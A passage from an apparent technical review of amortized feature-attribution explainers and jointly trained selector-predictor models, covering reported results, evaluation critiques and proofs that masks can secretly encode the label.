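Here $K_m$ is the number of parts the mask keeps, so the reward is the class probability per kept part. Training uses a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that makes masks with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier can be a black box even during training. An extra term makes the average score for a class follow the classifier's probability for that class. Without this term, the explainer could not tell a golden retriever from a Siamese cat in a picture where these were the classifier's top two predictions.

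Pan and colleagues derive the reward from what they call the empirical attribution, which is proportional to the average of all possible masks, weighted by their rewards. Maximizing the expected reward can give different scores. Suppose an input has three features, and the class probability is 0.9 whenever the first is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The weighted average of the masks is 0.89 for the first feature and 0.38 for each of the other two, although they have no effect. The expected reward is highest when the mask always keeps only the first feature, which gives scores of 1, 0 and 0. Apart from its extra terms, FEX's objective therefore favors something like a smallest sufficient region. That is arguably a better target than the stated one, but it depends on the assumption that one patch with a class probability of 0.5 is better than two patches that together give 0.9.

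The argument about imitation holds for systematic errors but not for random ones. On the toxic-text data, Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained their one-pass explainer on estimates from 12 random orders, and its scores were more accurate than new estimates from the same sampling method. Training had averaged out the noise, as it did in *Stochastic Amortization*. The argument also doesn't apply to Pan and colleagues' main example, FastSHAP, because it needs no target scores. FastSHAP is limited by the definition of Shapley values, but that limit matters only to someone who wants a different kind of explanation.

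Pan and colleagues compared the methods on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The table's first two columns show the area under the accuracy curve as the researchers removed patches, starting with the most or least important. The next three measure agreement with human-drawn outlines. AttLRP traces the prediction back through the transformer's attention layers.

| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Overlap | Seconds per 1,000 images |
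|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million training images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.659 | 7.0 |
| FEX, 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.786 | 0.671 | 0.469 | 7.0 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 training images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.767 | 0.675 | 0.481 | 11.6 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.652 | 106.8 |
| RISE, 100 masks | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.302 | 260.2 |

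When trained on all of ImageNet, FEX has the best score on every measure. When both methods are trained on 50,000 images, FastSHAP leads on three of the five quality measures, while FEX has a clear lead when the most important patches are removed first. This comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that avoiding imitation raises quality. Pan and colleagues did not train FastSHAP on the full dataset because it was too slow. FEX's faster training is a practical advantage, but how well FastSHAP would have done with the same data is unknown.

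Each version went through its training set once, so increasing the set from 50,000 to 1.3 million images also meant about 26 times as much training. The large improvement may therefore come from the longer training as well as the extra data. Replacing the vision transformer with a U-Net as the explainer made less difference, raising the area for the most important patches only from 0.322 to 0.335.

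The table gives little information about FEX's own amortization gap, because Pan and colleagues did not search for the mask with the highest reward on individual images. They also ran RISE with only 100 masks, far fewer than Petsiuk and colleagues used. FEX is fast, taking 7 milliseconds per image after about five hours of training on one A100 graphics card. Including training, it takes less time than 100-mask RISE for more than about 71,000 images. If RISE's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, the threshold against 4,000-mask RISE would be about 1,700 images.

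### Training and testing on the same ten metrics

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train an explainer to imitate many methods, using only the explanations that do well on tests. For images, they start with the outputs of 14 methods, drop near-duplicates, and score the remaining explanations on ten faithfulness metrics. They discard any explanation that falls in roughly the bottom 13% to 22% on even one metric, and train a transformer to reproduce the rest. Training then shifts gradually to a second loss, which rewards a high correlation between the total importance the explainer assigns to a random set of features and the drop in the classifier's output when that set is removed.

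Guo and colleagues then rank the finished explainer against the original methods on the same ten metrics. Across twelve tasks covering images, text and tables, it has the best average rank on ten and ties for best on the other two.

Because of this circularity, these ranks are not independent evidence of faithfulness. Four of the ten metrics measure almost exactly the correlation that the second loss rewards, while most of the competing methods were not designed to maximize any of them. If the metrics share a flaw, such as sensitivity to the classifier's odd behaviour on partly erased inputs, training will push the explainer to exploit it, and the explainer will score higher as a result. A fairer test would use a measure that was not used in training, such as ROAR or a planted cue.

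The explainer cannot simply have memorized good scores for new images. It scores them without running the classifier, and its scores still predict how the classifier responds when parts of the image are removed. This result about amortization depends on how Guo and colleagues divided the data. They describe splitting pairs of inputs and explanations, and one input can have several pairs. If pairs from the same image ended up in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than it looks.

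Apart from the circularity, DeepFaith's average ranks can hide large differences in the scores themselves. On retinal scans classified by EfficientNet, DeepFaith has the best average rank, but its insertion score is 0.572, while an older gradient method reaches 0.853. Guo and colleagues also ran LIME and KernelSHAP with only ten samples per input, far below KernelSHAP's default, so the results don't show how DeepFaith compares with slow methods given enough time. For one ImageNet task, the appendix repeats the raw scores of the EfficientNet task, so readers can't check the ranking for that ImageNet task.

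The paper also offers a theorem that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics at once. The theorem assumes that some set of scores orders every possible removal correctly, but for some classifiers no such scores exist. Suppose a classifier needs at least one eye and at least one ear to recognize a cat. Hiding both eyes or both ears lowers its output, but hiding the left eye and left ear, or the right eye and right ear, does not. Correct scores would have to give each of the first two pairs a higher total than each of the last two. That is impossible because the first two pairs contain the same four parts as the last two, so their combined totals are equal.

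In DeepFaith, an explainer trained only to imitate fourteen existing methods had a deletion score of 0.463 (lower is better) on retinal scans classified by a vision transformer. Nine of the fourteen methods scored better. The methods make different systematic errors, so averaging them does not cancel the errors as it would random noise. Adding the second loss, which is based on the classifier's own responses, improved the score to 0.356, better than every original method except KernelSHAP. The second loss alone gave 0.830 because training failed to converge. Imitation was therefore a useful starting point, but the explainer needed the second loss to outperform most of the methods it had copied.

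### Two fast networks for heartbeats

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). It divides a heartbeat into the regions a cardiologist would name, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the middle. Each region gets an Owen value, a form of Shapley value that keeps the features of a region together when dividing the credit. A generator removes a region by replacing it with a plausible alternative, so the classifier always receives a realistic signal. Explaining each heartbeat takes many runs of the generator and the classifier.

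A network trained to predict the Owen values avoids most of these runs. In the main text, Menadjiev and colleagues report that it is about a thousand times faster than the slow method, which takes 17.9 seconds per beat. They write that on real data the network's faithfulness "tracks the exact game", their term for the slow computation. Faithfulness here is the rank correlation between a region's importance and the change in the classifier's output when the generator replaces the region. On ECGs, the slow method scores 0.872 and the network scores 0.556, which is more than a third lower and hardly fits their description.

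The ECG label on these numbers is almost certainly a mistake. The detailed results in the appendix give the same pair for synthetic signals, and the paper's main comparison of methods also lists 0.872 for the slow method on synthetic signals and 0.828 on ECG. The appendix gives these scores:

| Data | Slow method | Fast network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 | 0.32 |
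| Synthetic signals with extra patient-style variables | 0.921 | 0.694 | 0.23 |
| ECG | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.05 |
| Second ECG dataset (LUDB) | 0.657 | 0.533 | 0.12 |

On the main ECG dataset, the network and the slow method differ by 0.05, which is small enough to say that the network "tracks" the slow method, although the difference is statistically significant. On the second ECG dataset, the measured difference is more than twice as large. Menadjiev and colleagues call the two methods "statistically indistinguishable" there, but they tested only 20 beats, too few to establish that the methods are equally good.

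The mix-up may have arisen because the paper describes two fast networks, and the other one happened to score 0.556 on ECG. That network, which uses FastSHAP's objective, takes 0.006 seconds per beat, about 2,000 times faster than the slow method's median of 12.55 seconds. The network in the table takes 0.035 seconds, about 360 times faster. Only the less faithful network achieves the thousandfold speed-up, and neither network has both that speed-up and the score of 0.776.

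The more faithful network is slower because a program must first hide parts of the heartbeat in turn and record the classifier's responses, which the network takes as input along with the signal. This extra input may explain much of the improvement, but Menadjiev and colleagues changed the network's design and training targets at the same time. If someone updated the classifier, the recorded responses would also change, so the network would have at least some information about the new version. It would still process those responses using what it learned from the old one.

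Both networks adjust their scores to add up exactly to the change in the classifier's output. In a separate test on synthetic signals, the faster network met this condition but had a faithfulness of −0.183, which means it ranked the regions slightly worse than random. As in the example of the changed classifier, the individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct.

### Screening and disputes

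The amortization gap is easiest to accept when there are many inputs to screen. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed 20 hours to compute reference scores for 4,000 Yelp reviews, or 18 seconds each. At that rate, 100,000 reviews would take 500 hours, but if a one-pass explainer picked out the 1,000 most suspicious, slow explanations for those would take only five. A wrong score then usually leads only to a wasted check or a missed case, and random errors largely cancel in averages over the whole collection, though errors shared by all the explanations do not. If the explainer never marks a certain cue, screening won't find it, so some of the slow explanations should be for randomly chosen inputs.

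In a dispute over one decision, such as a rejected loan, there is little reason to rely on a one-pass explanation. The average error is a poor guide to the error in a single case, and people may be especially likely to contest decisions about unusual cases, where the explainer is least reliable. A one-pass explanation also saves little time, since a slow one took about 18 seconds for a Yelp review and 13 for a heartbeat. Repeating the slow explanation also shows how much its scores vary. But it has to use the version of the classifier that made the decision, so whoever runs the system needs to keep a copy of every version.

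## Selectors trained together with a predictor, 2016 to 2019

A frozen classifier gives unreliable output on masked inputs, and a surrogate model, which learns from random masks, has to handle every possible subset of features. A 400-word review has more than $10^{19}$ subsets of ten words. A second line of work trains two networks together, a selector that chooses which features stay visible and a new predictor that learns to predict the label from those features. The predictor's task is easier than the surrogate's because it only has to handle subsets that the selector produces, and the two networks adapt to each other as they train.

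Jethani and colleagues, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective that these methods share as

$$\max_{\beta,\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\beta(s \mid x)} \Big[ \log q_\theta(y \mid h(x,s)) - \lambda R(s) \Big]$$

The selector outputs a distribution $p_\beta(s \mid x)$ over binary masks $s$, $h(x,s)$ hides the features where $s$ is 0, and $q_\theta$ is the predictor. $R(s)$ measures the size of the mask, usually by counting visible features. Suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 from three words and 0.95 from ten. The extra seven words raise the log-likelihood by 0.054, but with $\lambda = 0.01$ per word they raise the penalty by 0.07, so the three-word mask scores better. Training uses no correct masks, and the selector learns only from how well the predictor does.

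### Choosing words in beer reviews

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used this design for text a year before the first masking network for images. They wanted a model that justifies its own predictions, rather than a way to explain an existing classifier, and called the selected words a rationale. In their main experiment, the model predicts the rating a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance, smell or palate. For a five-star appearance rating, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

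Their selector is a recurrent network that processes the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. One version decides on each word separately, and another also takes the earlier choices into account. The predictor minimizes squared error instead of maximizing a log-likelihood, since the ratings are numbers. The penalty has two parts:

$$\Omega(s) = \lambda_1 \sum_t s_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |s_t - s_{t-1}|$$

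The first part of the penalty counts the selected words, and the second counts how often the selection starts or stops. Selecting five neighbouring words in the middle of a review involves two such changes, while selecting five scattered words involves ten. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ for the rationale experiments, so the penalty is $9\lambda_1$ for the neighbouring words and $25\lambda_1$ for the scattered ones.

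Each word is either in or out, so gradients can't pass through the selection. Lei and colleagues therefore use a score-function gradient, the policy-gradient technique that FEX later used for images. With $c(s)$ for the total cost of a selection,

$$\nabla_\beta \, \mathbb{E}_s[c(s)] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[c(s) \, \nabla_\beta \log p_\beta(s \mid x)\big]$$

The program estimates the average on the right from a few sampled selections.

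Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had labelled every sentence with the aspects it describes. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model, which weights the words but still processes all of them. The figures were 95.1% against 88.4% for smell and 80.2% against 65.3% for palate. In a separate experiment on predicting all aspects, the error was close to that of the best full-text model even when the selector kept few words.

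The high precision depended partly on the choice of training data. Reviewers who like a beer's smell tend to like its appearance too, and the correlation between the ratings of two aspects averages 63.5%, so a selector could predict the appearance rating from words about the smell. Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. The precision score is also lenient, since any word or punctuation mark in the right sentence counts as correct.

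They ran a second test on questions from the AskUbuntu forum, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. They had no annotated rationales for this task, so they judged the selections by retrieval accuracy, on the assumption that "better rationales achieve higher performance". Using 11.6% of the words in a question's body, the model scored 54.6 for retrieval, compared with 53.0 using the full body and 60.0 using the title.

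### L2X and mutual information

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, applied joint training to an existing classifier. Their method, L2X, selects exactly $k$ features per input and maximizes the mutual information between the selected features and the classifier's output:

$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_m(Y \mid X_S)}{p_m(Y)}\right]$$

$X_S$ stands for the selected features and $Y$ for a label drawn from the classifier's output probabilities $p_m$. Mutual information measures how much the features reduce uncertainty about that label. With two equally common classes, it is 0.69 if the features always determine the class and 0.37 if they always make one class 90% likely.

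The denominator doesn't depend on the selection, so only $\mathbb{E}[\log p_m(Y \mid X_S)]$ matters. Computing it would require averaging the classifier's output over everything the hidden features might have been. L2X replaces the unknown distribution with a predictor $q$, using the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_m(Y \mid X_S)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_S)\big]$$

The difference between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ matches $p_m$. Training the predictor therefore tightens the bound, and training the selector raises it. The result is the joint objective, but with a fixed number of features instead of a penalty and the classifier's output instead of the true label. *Explaining by Removing* notes that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate for the classifier, and the information-theoretic interpretation holds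 only if the predictor's output equals the true probability given the visible features.

L2X avoids the noisy score-function gradient by making the selection approximately continuous. The selector gives every feature $i$ a probability $p_i$. The program adds random noise $G_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to $\log p_i$ and computes

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}$$

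The temperature $\tau$ controls how close this comes to choosing a single feature. If three features have noisy scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.19. At L2X's temperature of 0.1, the weights are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.0001. L2X makes $k$ such draws and gives each feature its largest weight from any of them. Two draws can pick the same feature, so the predictor sometimes receives fewer than $k$ features during training. After training, L2X takes the $k$ features with the highest scores.

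Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on synthetic data with ten features, where they knew which ones mattered. In one dataset, the label depends on the product of two features, neither of which predicts it alone, and L2X tied for the best result. In another, a switch feature decides whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 determine the label. L2X had the best median rank there for the five features that matter for an input. But the median can hide a serious omission. If a method ranks the switch feature last and the other four first, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and their median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking of 1 to 5.

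L2X explained a convolutional network's classifications of film reviews by selecting ten words from each review. When Chen and colleagues gave the network only those words, with zeros in place of the rest, its prediction matched the one for the full review in over 90% of cases. With one sentence per review and a different network, the predictions matched in about 85% of cases. On images of handwritten threes and eights, four of 49 patches were enough for a match in 95.8% of cases. The original classifiers were never trained with the selector, so they could not have adapted to its choices. The drawback of this test is that they had to process mostly blank inputs.

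People who saw only the ten words agreed with the network's prediction in 84.4% of cases, compared with 83.3% in an earlier study in which people read full reviews. Removing 95% of the words from an average 231-word review is unlikely to make its sentiment clearer. The high agreement may be partly because the selector has already processed the whole review. Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal selector chooses the features that, on their own, make the classifier's output most probable. If the network confidently classifies a mixed review as positive, such a selector would favor praise over complaints. Readers would then agree with the prediction without learning that the network had also processed evidence against it.

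### INVASE and a variable number of features

A fixed $k$ doesn't suit every input. A two-line review may have only three relevant words, so a selector that must pick ten will add seven irrelevant ones. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector outputs a probability for each feature, and the method includes each feature independently with that probability. A penalty of $\lambda$ per selected feature discourages large masks.

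INVASE trains the selector with a score-function gradient, as Lei and colleagues did, and adds a third network to reduce its noise. This baseline network $q_\phi$ predicts the label from all the features. In the notation of the joint objective, the selector's gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(\log q_\theta(y \mid h(x,s)) - \log q_\phi(y \mid x) - \lambda \lVert s \rVert_0\big) \, \nabla_\beta \log p_\beta(s \mid x)\Big]$$

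where $\lVert s \rVert_0$ is the number of selected features. Suppose the label of one input is hard to predict, and its probability is 0.50 with all features and 0.45 with a certain mask. For an easy input, the figures are 0.95 and 0.60. Going by the predictor's log-likelihood alone, the mask for the hard input looks worse, at −0.80 compared with −0.51. After subtracting the baseline, the values are −0.11 and −0.46, which correctly shows that the mask for the easy input loses more information. The baseline is the same for every mask of an input, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

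Yoon and colleagues report that INVASE significantly outperformed existing methods on synthetic and real data. Both INVASE and L2X were tested on data with switch features, and Jethani and colleagues later re-examined them on such data.

### Why accuracy counted as evidence

The argument for joint training is that the predictor receives only the selected features, so if it predicts the label well, those features must be enough to determine it. Attention weights don't guarantee this, because an attention model can still use words with low weights. The penalty or the limit $k$ keeps the selection short, and Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that a short selection is interpretable. On this view, if the predictor is accurate with few features, the selector has found the evidence.

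The argument is incomplete because the predictor also receives the pattern of the mask. If zeros replace the hidden words, the predictor can detect whether the selector kept the first word or the last. The selector processes the complete input before choosing, so it may already have inferred the label. Its choice can then convey the label even if the selected word is meaningless. Jethani and colleagues proved this possibility in general form in 2021.

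### Full stops for praise, commas for complaints

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first clear warning. Jaakkola, who had worked on the beer-review model, was one of its co-authors. The paper describes a selector that keeps only the first word of a negative text and only the last word of a positive one. The predictor can then be perfectly accurate from a single word, and the selection is as short as possible, but it explains nothing. A selector could equally mark full stops in positive texts and commas in negative ones. The paper calls this form of encoding degeneration.

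Yu and colleagues looked for such a code between selector and predictor in the 2016 method. They trained it on passages about a beer's appearance and let the selector choose at most about 20% of the words, in no more than three pieces. The selector tended to pick colours. From a passage that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose only "dark-brown/black color". Most such passages begin with the colour, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. This evidence is only suggestive, because colour may itself affect a rating for appearance. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for the full text. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a code that does not carry over to new reviews.

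A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues built an "introspective" selector, which also receives a classifier's prediction from the full text. They hoped this would raise accuracy but also expected it to make encoding easier. The table shows results on full reviews, with 10% of the words selected, and on passages about appearance alone, with about eight words selected. Precision again means agreement with human annotation. The last column is the accuracy of a separate predictor that receives only the words left out.

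| Selector | Full reviews: accuracy (%) | Full reviews: precision (%) | Appearance passages: accuracy (%) | Accuracy from words left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| 2016 method | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 method with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

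Without the complement predictor, the introspective selector has the highest accuracy of the five explainers on both tasks, almost equal to the 87.6% and 87.1% obtained with the full text. Higher accuracy is usually taken to mean a better explainer, which would rank this selector first even though its precision on full reviews is far below that of the 2016 method. On the appearance passages, removing the words it chose also hurts prediction less than removing random words does.

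### The complement predictor

To prevent encoding, Yu and colleagues add a third network during training. This complement predictor tries to predict the label from the words left out, while the selector tries to make it fail. Write $L_p$ for the predictor's loss and $L_c$ for the complement predictor's. The selector pays an extra penalty of

$$\max\{L_p - L_c + h, \; 0\}$$

which disappears once the complement predictor's loss is higher by at least the margin $h$. With $h = 0.5$, losses of 0.3 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.4, and losses of 0.3 and 0.9 give none. (For stability, the training program uses accuracies in place of the two losses.) Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently proposed a similar three-network design in 2018 to find personal attacks in online comments.

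If the selector keeps only the first or last word, nearly all the evidence remains for the complement predictor, and the selector incurs the penalty. The gaps in the remaining text also show which positions the selector chose, so the complement predictor can learn a code based on position just as the predictor can.

In the table, adding the complement predictor raises the introspective selector's precision from 68.4% to 85.7% and lowers its accuracy by about one point. The complement predictor also improves the 2016 method slightly on every measure. Yu and colleagues then hid the selected words and asked two people to guess the sentiment of the appearance passages from the remaining words. They were right 63.5% of the time with the 2016 method and 58.0% with the introspective selector and complement predictor, compared with 50% by chance.

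The selection still left out a lot of evidence. Even with the complement predictor in training, a network could predict the appearance rating from the unselected words with over 73% accuracy. On AskUbuntu, the 20% of words selected by the full method gave a retrieval score of 48.6, and the remaining words gave 48.4. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to their training procedure and partly to the many informative words in each question, which a short selection can't cover.

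They also prove that any selection that is sufficient, compact and leaves too little evidence in the rest of the input minimizes their objective. But it can still be a poor explanation. Suppose an input has three independent yes-or-no features, and the label equals the second feature when the first is "yes" and the third when it is "no". A selector that shows only the feature the label equals gives the predictor the exact label. The other two features carry no information about the label, so the complement predictor can only guess and the penalty is zero. The first feature never appears in an explanation, even though it determines which of the other two sets the label for every input.

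## The 2021 proof that a mask can carry the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?*, by Jethani and colleagues, showed that L2X can classify pictures of handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when its selector keeps only one of each picture's 784 pixels. The brightness of any one pixel reveals little about the digit. If a predictor always received the same pixel, either black or white, it could give only two different answers, so it would be right at most 20% of the time if the ten digits were equally common. L2X does much better because its selector can keep a different pixel for each picture, and the position of that pixel conveys the digit.

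Yu and colleagues had described codes of this kind for text in 2019 and found signs of one in a trained model. Jethani and colleagues proved that the joint training objective rewards such codes. They also proposed EVAL-X, a test that can detect the codes, and REAL-X, a way to train a selector without letting the predictor learn a code.

### Counting the masks

A selector that keeps at most one of 784 pixels can produce 785 different masks, one for each pixel and one that hides everything. A choice among 785 options can convey $\log_2 785 \approx 9.6$ bits of information, while naming one of ten digits takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. The selector could reserve 78 pixels for each digit and still have some left over. A code can work like this:

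1. The selector processes the whole picture and recognizes, for example, a 7.
2. It keeps a pixel that the two networks have come to associate with 7.
3. The program hides the other 783 pixels.
4. The predictor detects which position is still visible and outputs 7, whatever the pixel's brightness.

The selector does all the classifying, and the predictor only looks up the answer. The user gets a single dot as the explanation.

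The code can arise during training without anyone designing it. Suppose that early on, the selector happens to keep pixel 300 slightly more often for sevens than for other digits. The predictor can lower its loss by raising the probability of 7 whenever pixel 300 is visible. The selector then scores better if it keeps pixel 300 for more of the sevens, which makes the pixel's presence more informative, and the cycle repeats.

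Information theory separates the two sources of the predictor's accuracy. Write $S$ for the mask, $X_S$ for the visible values and $Y$ for the label. As long as the predictor can tell which features are hidden, the information it receives about the label is

$$I(Y; X_S, S) = \underbrace{I(Y; S)}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X_S \mid S)}_{\text{values}}$$

Joint training increases the total information supplied by the mask's pattern and the pixel values, regardless of how much each contributes. In a perfect one-pixel code, the pattern alone supplies all 3.3 bits.

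A larger number of classes offers little protection. A selector that keeps at most one of 196 patches can produce only 197 masks, too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own mask. If it can keep up to two patches, it can produce 19,307 masks, which is more than enough.

### One feature is enough

Lemma 1 in the paper states that at the optimum of the joint objective, the selector keeps at most one feature. It has three conditions:

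- The input determines the label.
- There are no more classes than features.
- The penalty $R$ grows with the number of visible features.

The proof reserves feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2 and so on. It then changes any given selector and predictor. Whenever the selector would have kept one or more features, it now keeps only the feature reserved for the correct class. Whenever only feature $k$ is visible, the predictor now gives class $k$ a probability of 1. Empty masks stay as they were.

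For every changed mask, the log-likelihood is now $\log 1 = 0$, the highest possible value, and the penalty is no larger than before. If the original selector ever kept two or more features, the penalty is strictly smaller, so the original pair of networks was not optimal. The selector can always find the correct class because the input determines the label, and there are always enough features to reserve.

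A code can score much higher on the objective than an honest selector. Suppose the honest selector keeps 20 pixels, the predictor's average log-likelihood is −0.05, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 per pixel. The objective is then $-0.05 - 0.20 = -0.25$. A perfect code that keeps one pixel has a log-likelihood of 0 and scores −0.01. One might double $\lambda$ to get shorter explanations, but with the same masks the scores become −0.45 and −0.02, which widens the code's lead from 0.24 to 0.43.

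The first condition is less restrictive than it looks. If the aim is to explain which class an existing classifier ranks highest, the input always determines that class. If the true labels are noisy, the selector can convey a rounded probability instead of a class. With two classes and eleven features, masks that show at most one feature can distinguish twelve levels of probability, so the rounding error is at most about 0.04. For an input whose true probability is near 0.5, an error of that size lowers the expected log-likelihood by less than 0.004.

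The lemma describes the optimum, which training may never reach. For example, a selector too small to classify the input also can't encode the label accurately. The proof therefore shows that the objective favours masks that encode the label, but only experiments can show how far trained networks do this.

### Codes that also use the values

The one-pixel code ignores the visible value completely, but a code can also combine values with positions. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a definition that covers both cases. A selector is free of what they call label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

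$$p(y \mid x_s) = p(y \mid x_s, \; \text{the selector chose } s)$$

The left side is the probability of the label given only the visible values. The right side is the same probability, but also given that this particular selector chose to show those values. If the two sides differ, the mask carries information about the label.

Their example has two independent yes-or-no features, and the label is the sum of the two:

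| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each row is equally likely, so if someone sees only that the first feature is 1, the label has an equal chance of being 1 or 2. But this selector shows the first feature only when both are 1, so a predictor trained with it can answer 2 with certainty. The predictor is right every time, although the selector hides five of the eight feature values in the table.

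### Switch features disappear

Lemma 2 applies even when the label is partly random. It concerns switch features, which determine which other features matter, and assumes that the label's probability follows a decision tree. Each split tests a switch feature, and each leaf has its own set of features that determine the label's probability. The selector can show only the features of the leaf that the input reaches. If different leaves use different sets, the pattern of the mask identifies the leaf. Showing the switch features as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction, so the optimal selector leaves them out.

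The simplest such tree has three independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one split:

- If $x_1 = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 when $x_2 = 1$ and 0.1 when $x_2 = 0$.
- If $x_1 = 0$, the same rule applies with $x_3$ in place of $x_2$.

Take an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, and suppose only $x_2$ is visible. A predictor that ignores the pattern has to allow for both branches. In half of the cases $x_2$ determines the probability, which is then 0.9, and in the other half it is irrelevant and the probability averages 0.5, so the best prediction is 0.7. A predictor trained with the selector knows that $x_2$ is visible only when $x_1 = 1$, and predicts 0.9. With a penalty of 0.05 per feature, the scores are:

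| Visible features | Does the predictor use the pattern? | Expected log-likelihood | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | makes no difference | −0.325 | −0.425 |
| $x_2$ | no | −0.441 | −0.491 |
| $x_2$ | yes | −0.325 | −0.375 |

If the predictor ignores the pattern, showing $x_1$ improves the log-likelihood by 0.116, which exceeds the penalty. If the predictor uses the pattern, hiding $x_1$ is better for every input, even though $x_1$ always decides which of the other features counts. A user would conclude from these explanations that $x_1$ has no influence.

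In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove a more general result, which also covers switch features that affect the label directly. In one of their examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones. The predictor learns that a hidden temperature means sales, so the system marks temperature as unimportant on every warm day, even though it is the only feature that matters. They also derive a lower bound on how often such a system misidentifies important features, and the error rates in their experiments were often close to that bound.

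### What a frozen classifier can and cannot learn

The code works only if the predictor can learn it. A frozen classifier's weights don't change, so it can't learn to associate a visible pixel at position 300 with 7, however consistently the selector keeps that pixel. The selectors and masking networks trained against frozen classifiers from 2017 onwards therefore can't develop a code together with the classifier.

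A selector can still exploit the classifier's existing responses. If the classifier happens to output 7 for a picture with only pixel 412 visible, the selector can learn to keep pixel 412 for sevens, just as a masking network can learn adversarial masks. But the selector has to find a suitable response for each class, whereas joint training can create one.

Frozen classifiers probably give many such responses because their output on heavily masked inputs is unreliable. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* showed this on ImageNet by replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was therefore still in the pictures, but the original network could no longer use it. A selector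 trained against such a network may learn which patterns of missing pixels the network tolerates rather than which pixels contain the evidence.

### EVAL-X

EVAL-X avoids both problems by scoring masks with a surrogate model $q_\eta$, trained on labels and random masks. Jethani and colleagues fix the surrogate's weights, apply the selector's masks to new inputs and measure how well the surrogate predicts the labels. The score can be an accuracy or the average log-likelihood:

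$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\beta(s \mid x)} \, \log q_\eta(y \mid h(x,s))$$

The surrogate learned from random masks, in which the choice of pixels to keep is unrelated to the class. When the one-pixel code keeps pixel 300 to signal a 7, an ideal surrogate therefore bases its prediction only on the brightness of pixel 300.

A low score under EVAL-X doesn't prove encoding, because a selector that kept random pixels would also score badly. A better sign of encoding is a large difference between the accuracy of the selector's own predictor and the accuracy under EVAL-X. A high score doesn't rule out encoding either, because researchers later found ways to fool the test.

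### Why retraining learns the code

ROAR, the older test that erases pixels and retrains, does not solve the problem. It also applies each explanation's mask to the training pictures, so a new classifier trained on them can learn the code as the original predictor did. For the one-pixel digits, the position of the erased pixel in each training picture would reveal its label.

The effect on the score depends on which pixels the test erases. ROAR normally erases the most important pixels, and a fall in accuracy counts as a sign of a good explanation. If the pattern of erased pixels encodes the answer, accuracy stays high and the explanation looks worse than it is. Some researchers reverse the order, erasing the least important pixels first and taking high accuracy as the good sign. L2X's single pixels would probably score close to 96% on this version, because the new classifier would be trained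 on the same masked pictures as L2X's own predictor.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask's pattern can reveal in practice. They computed masks for CIFAR-10 pictures with several gradient-based methods and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for the most informative masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

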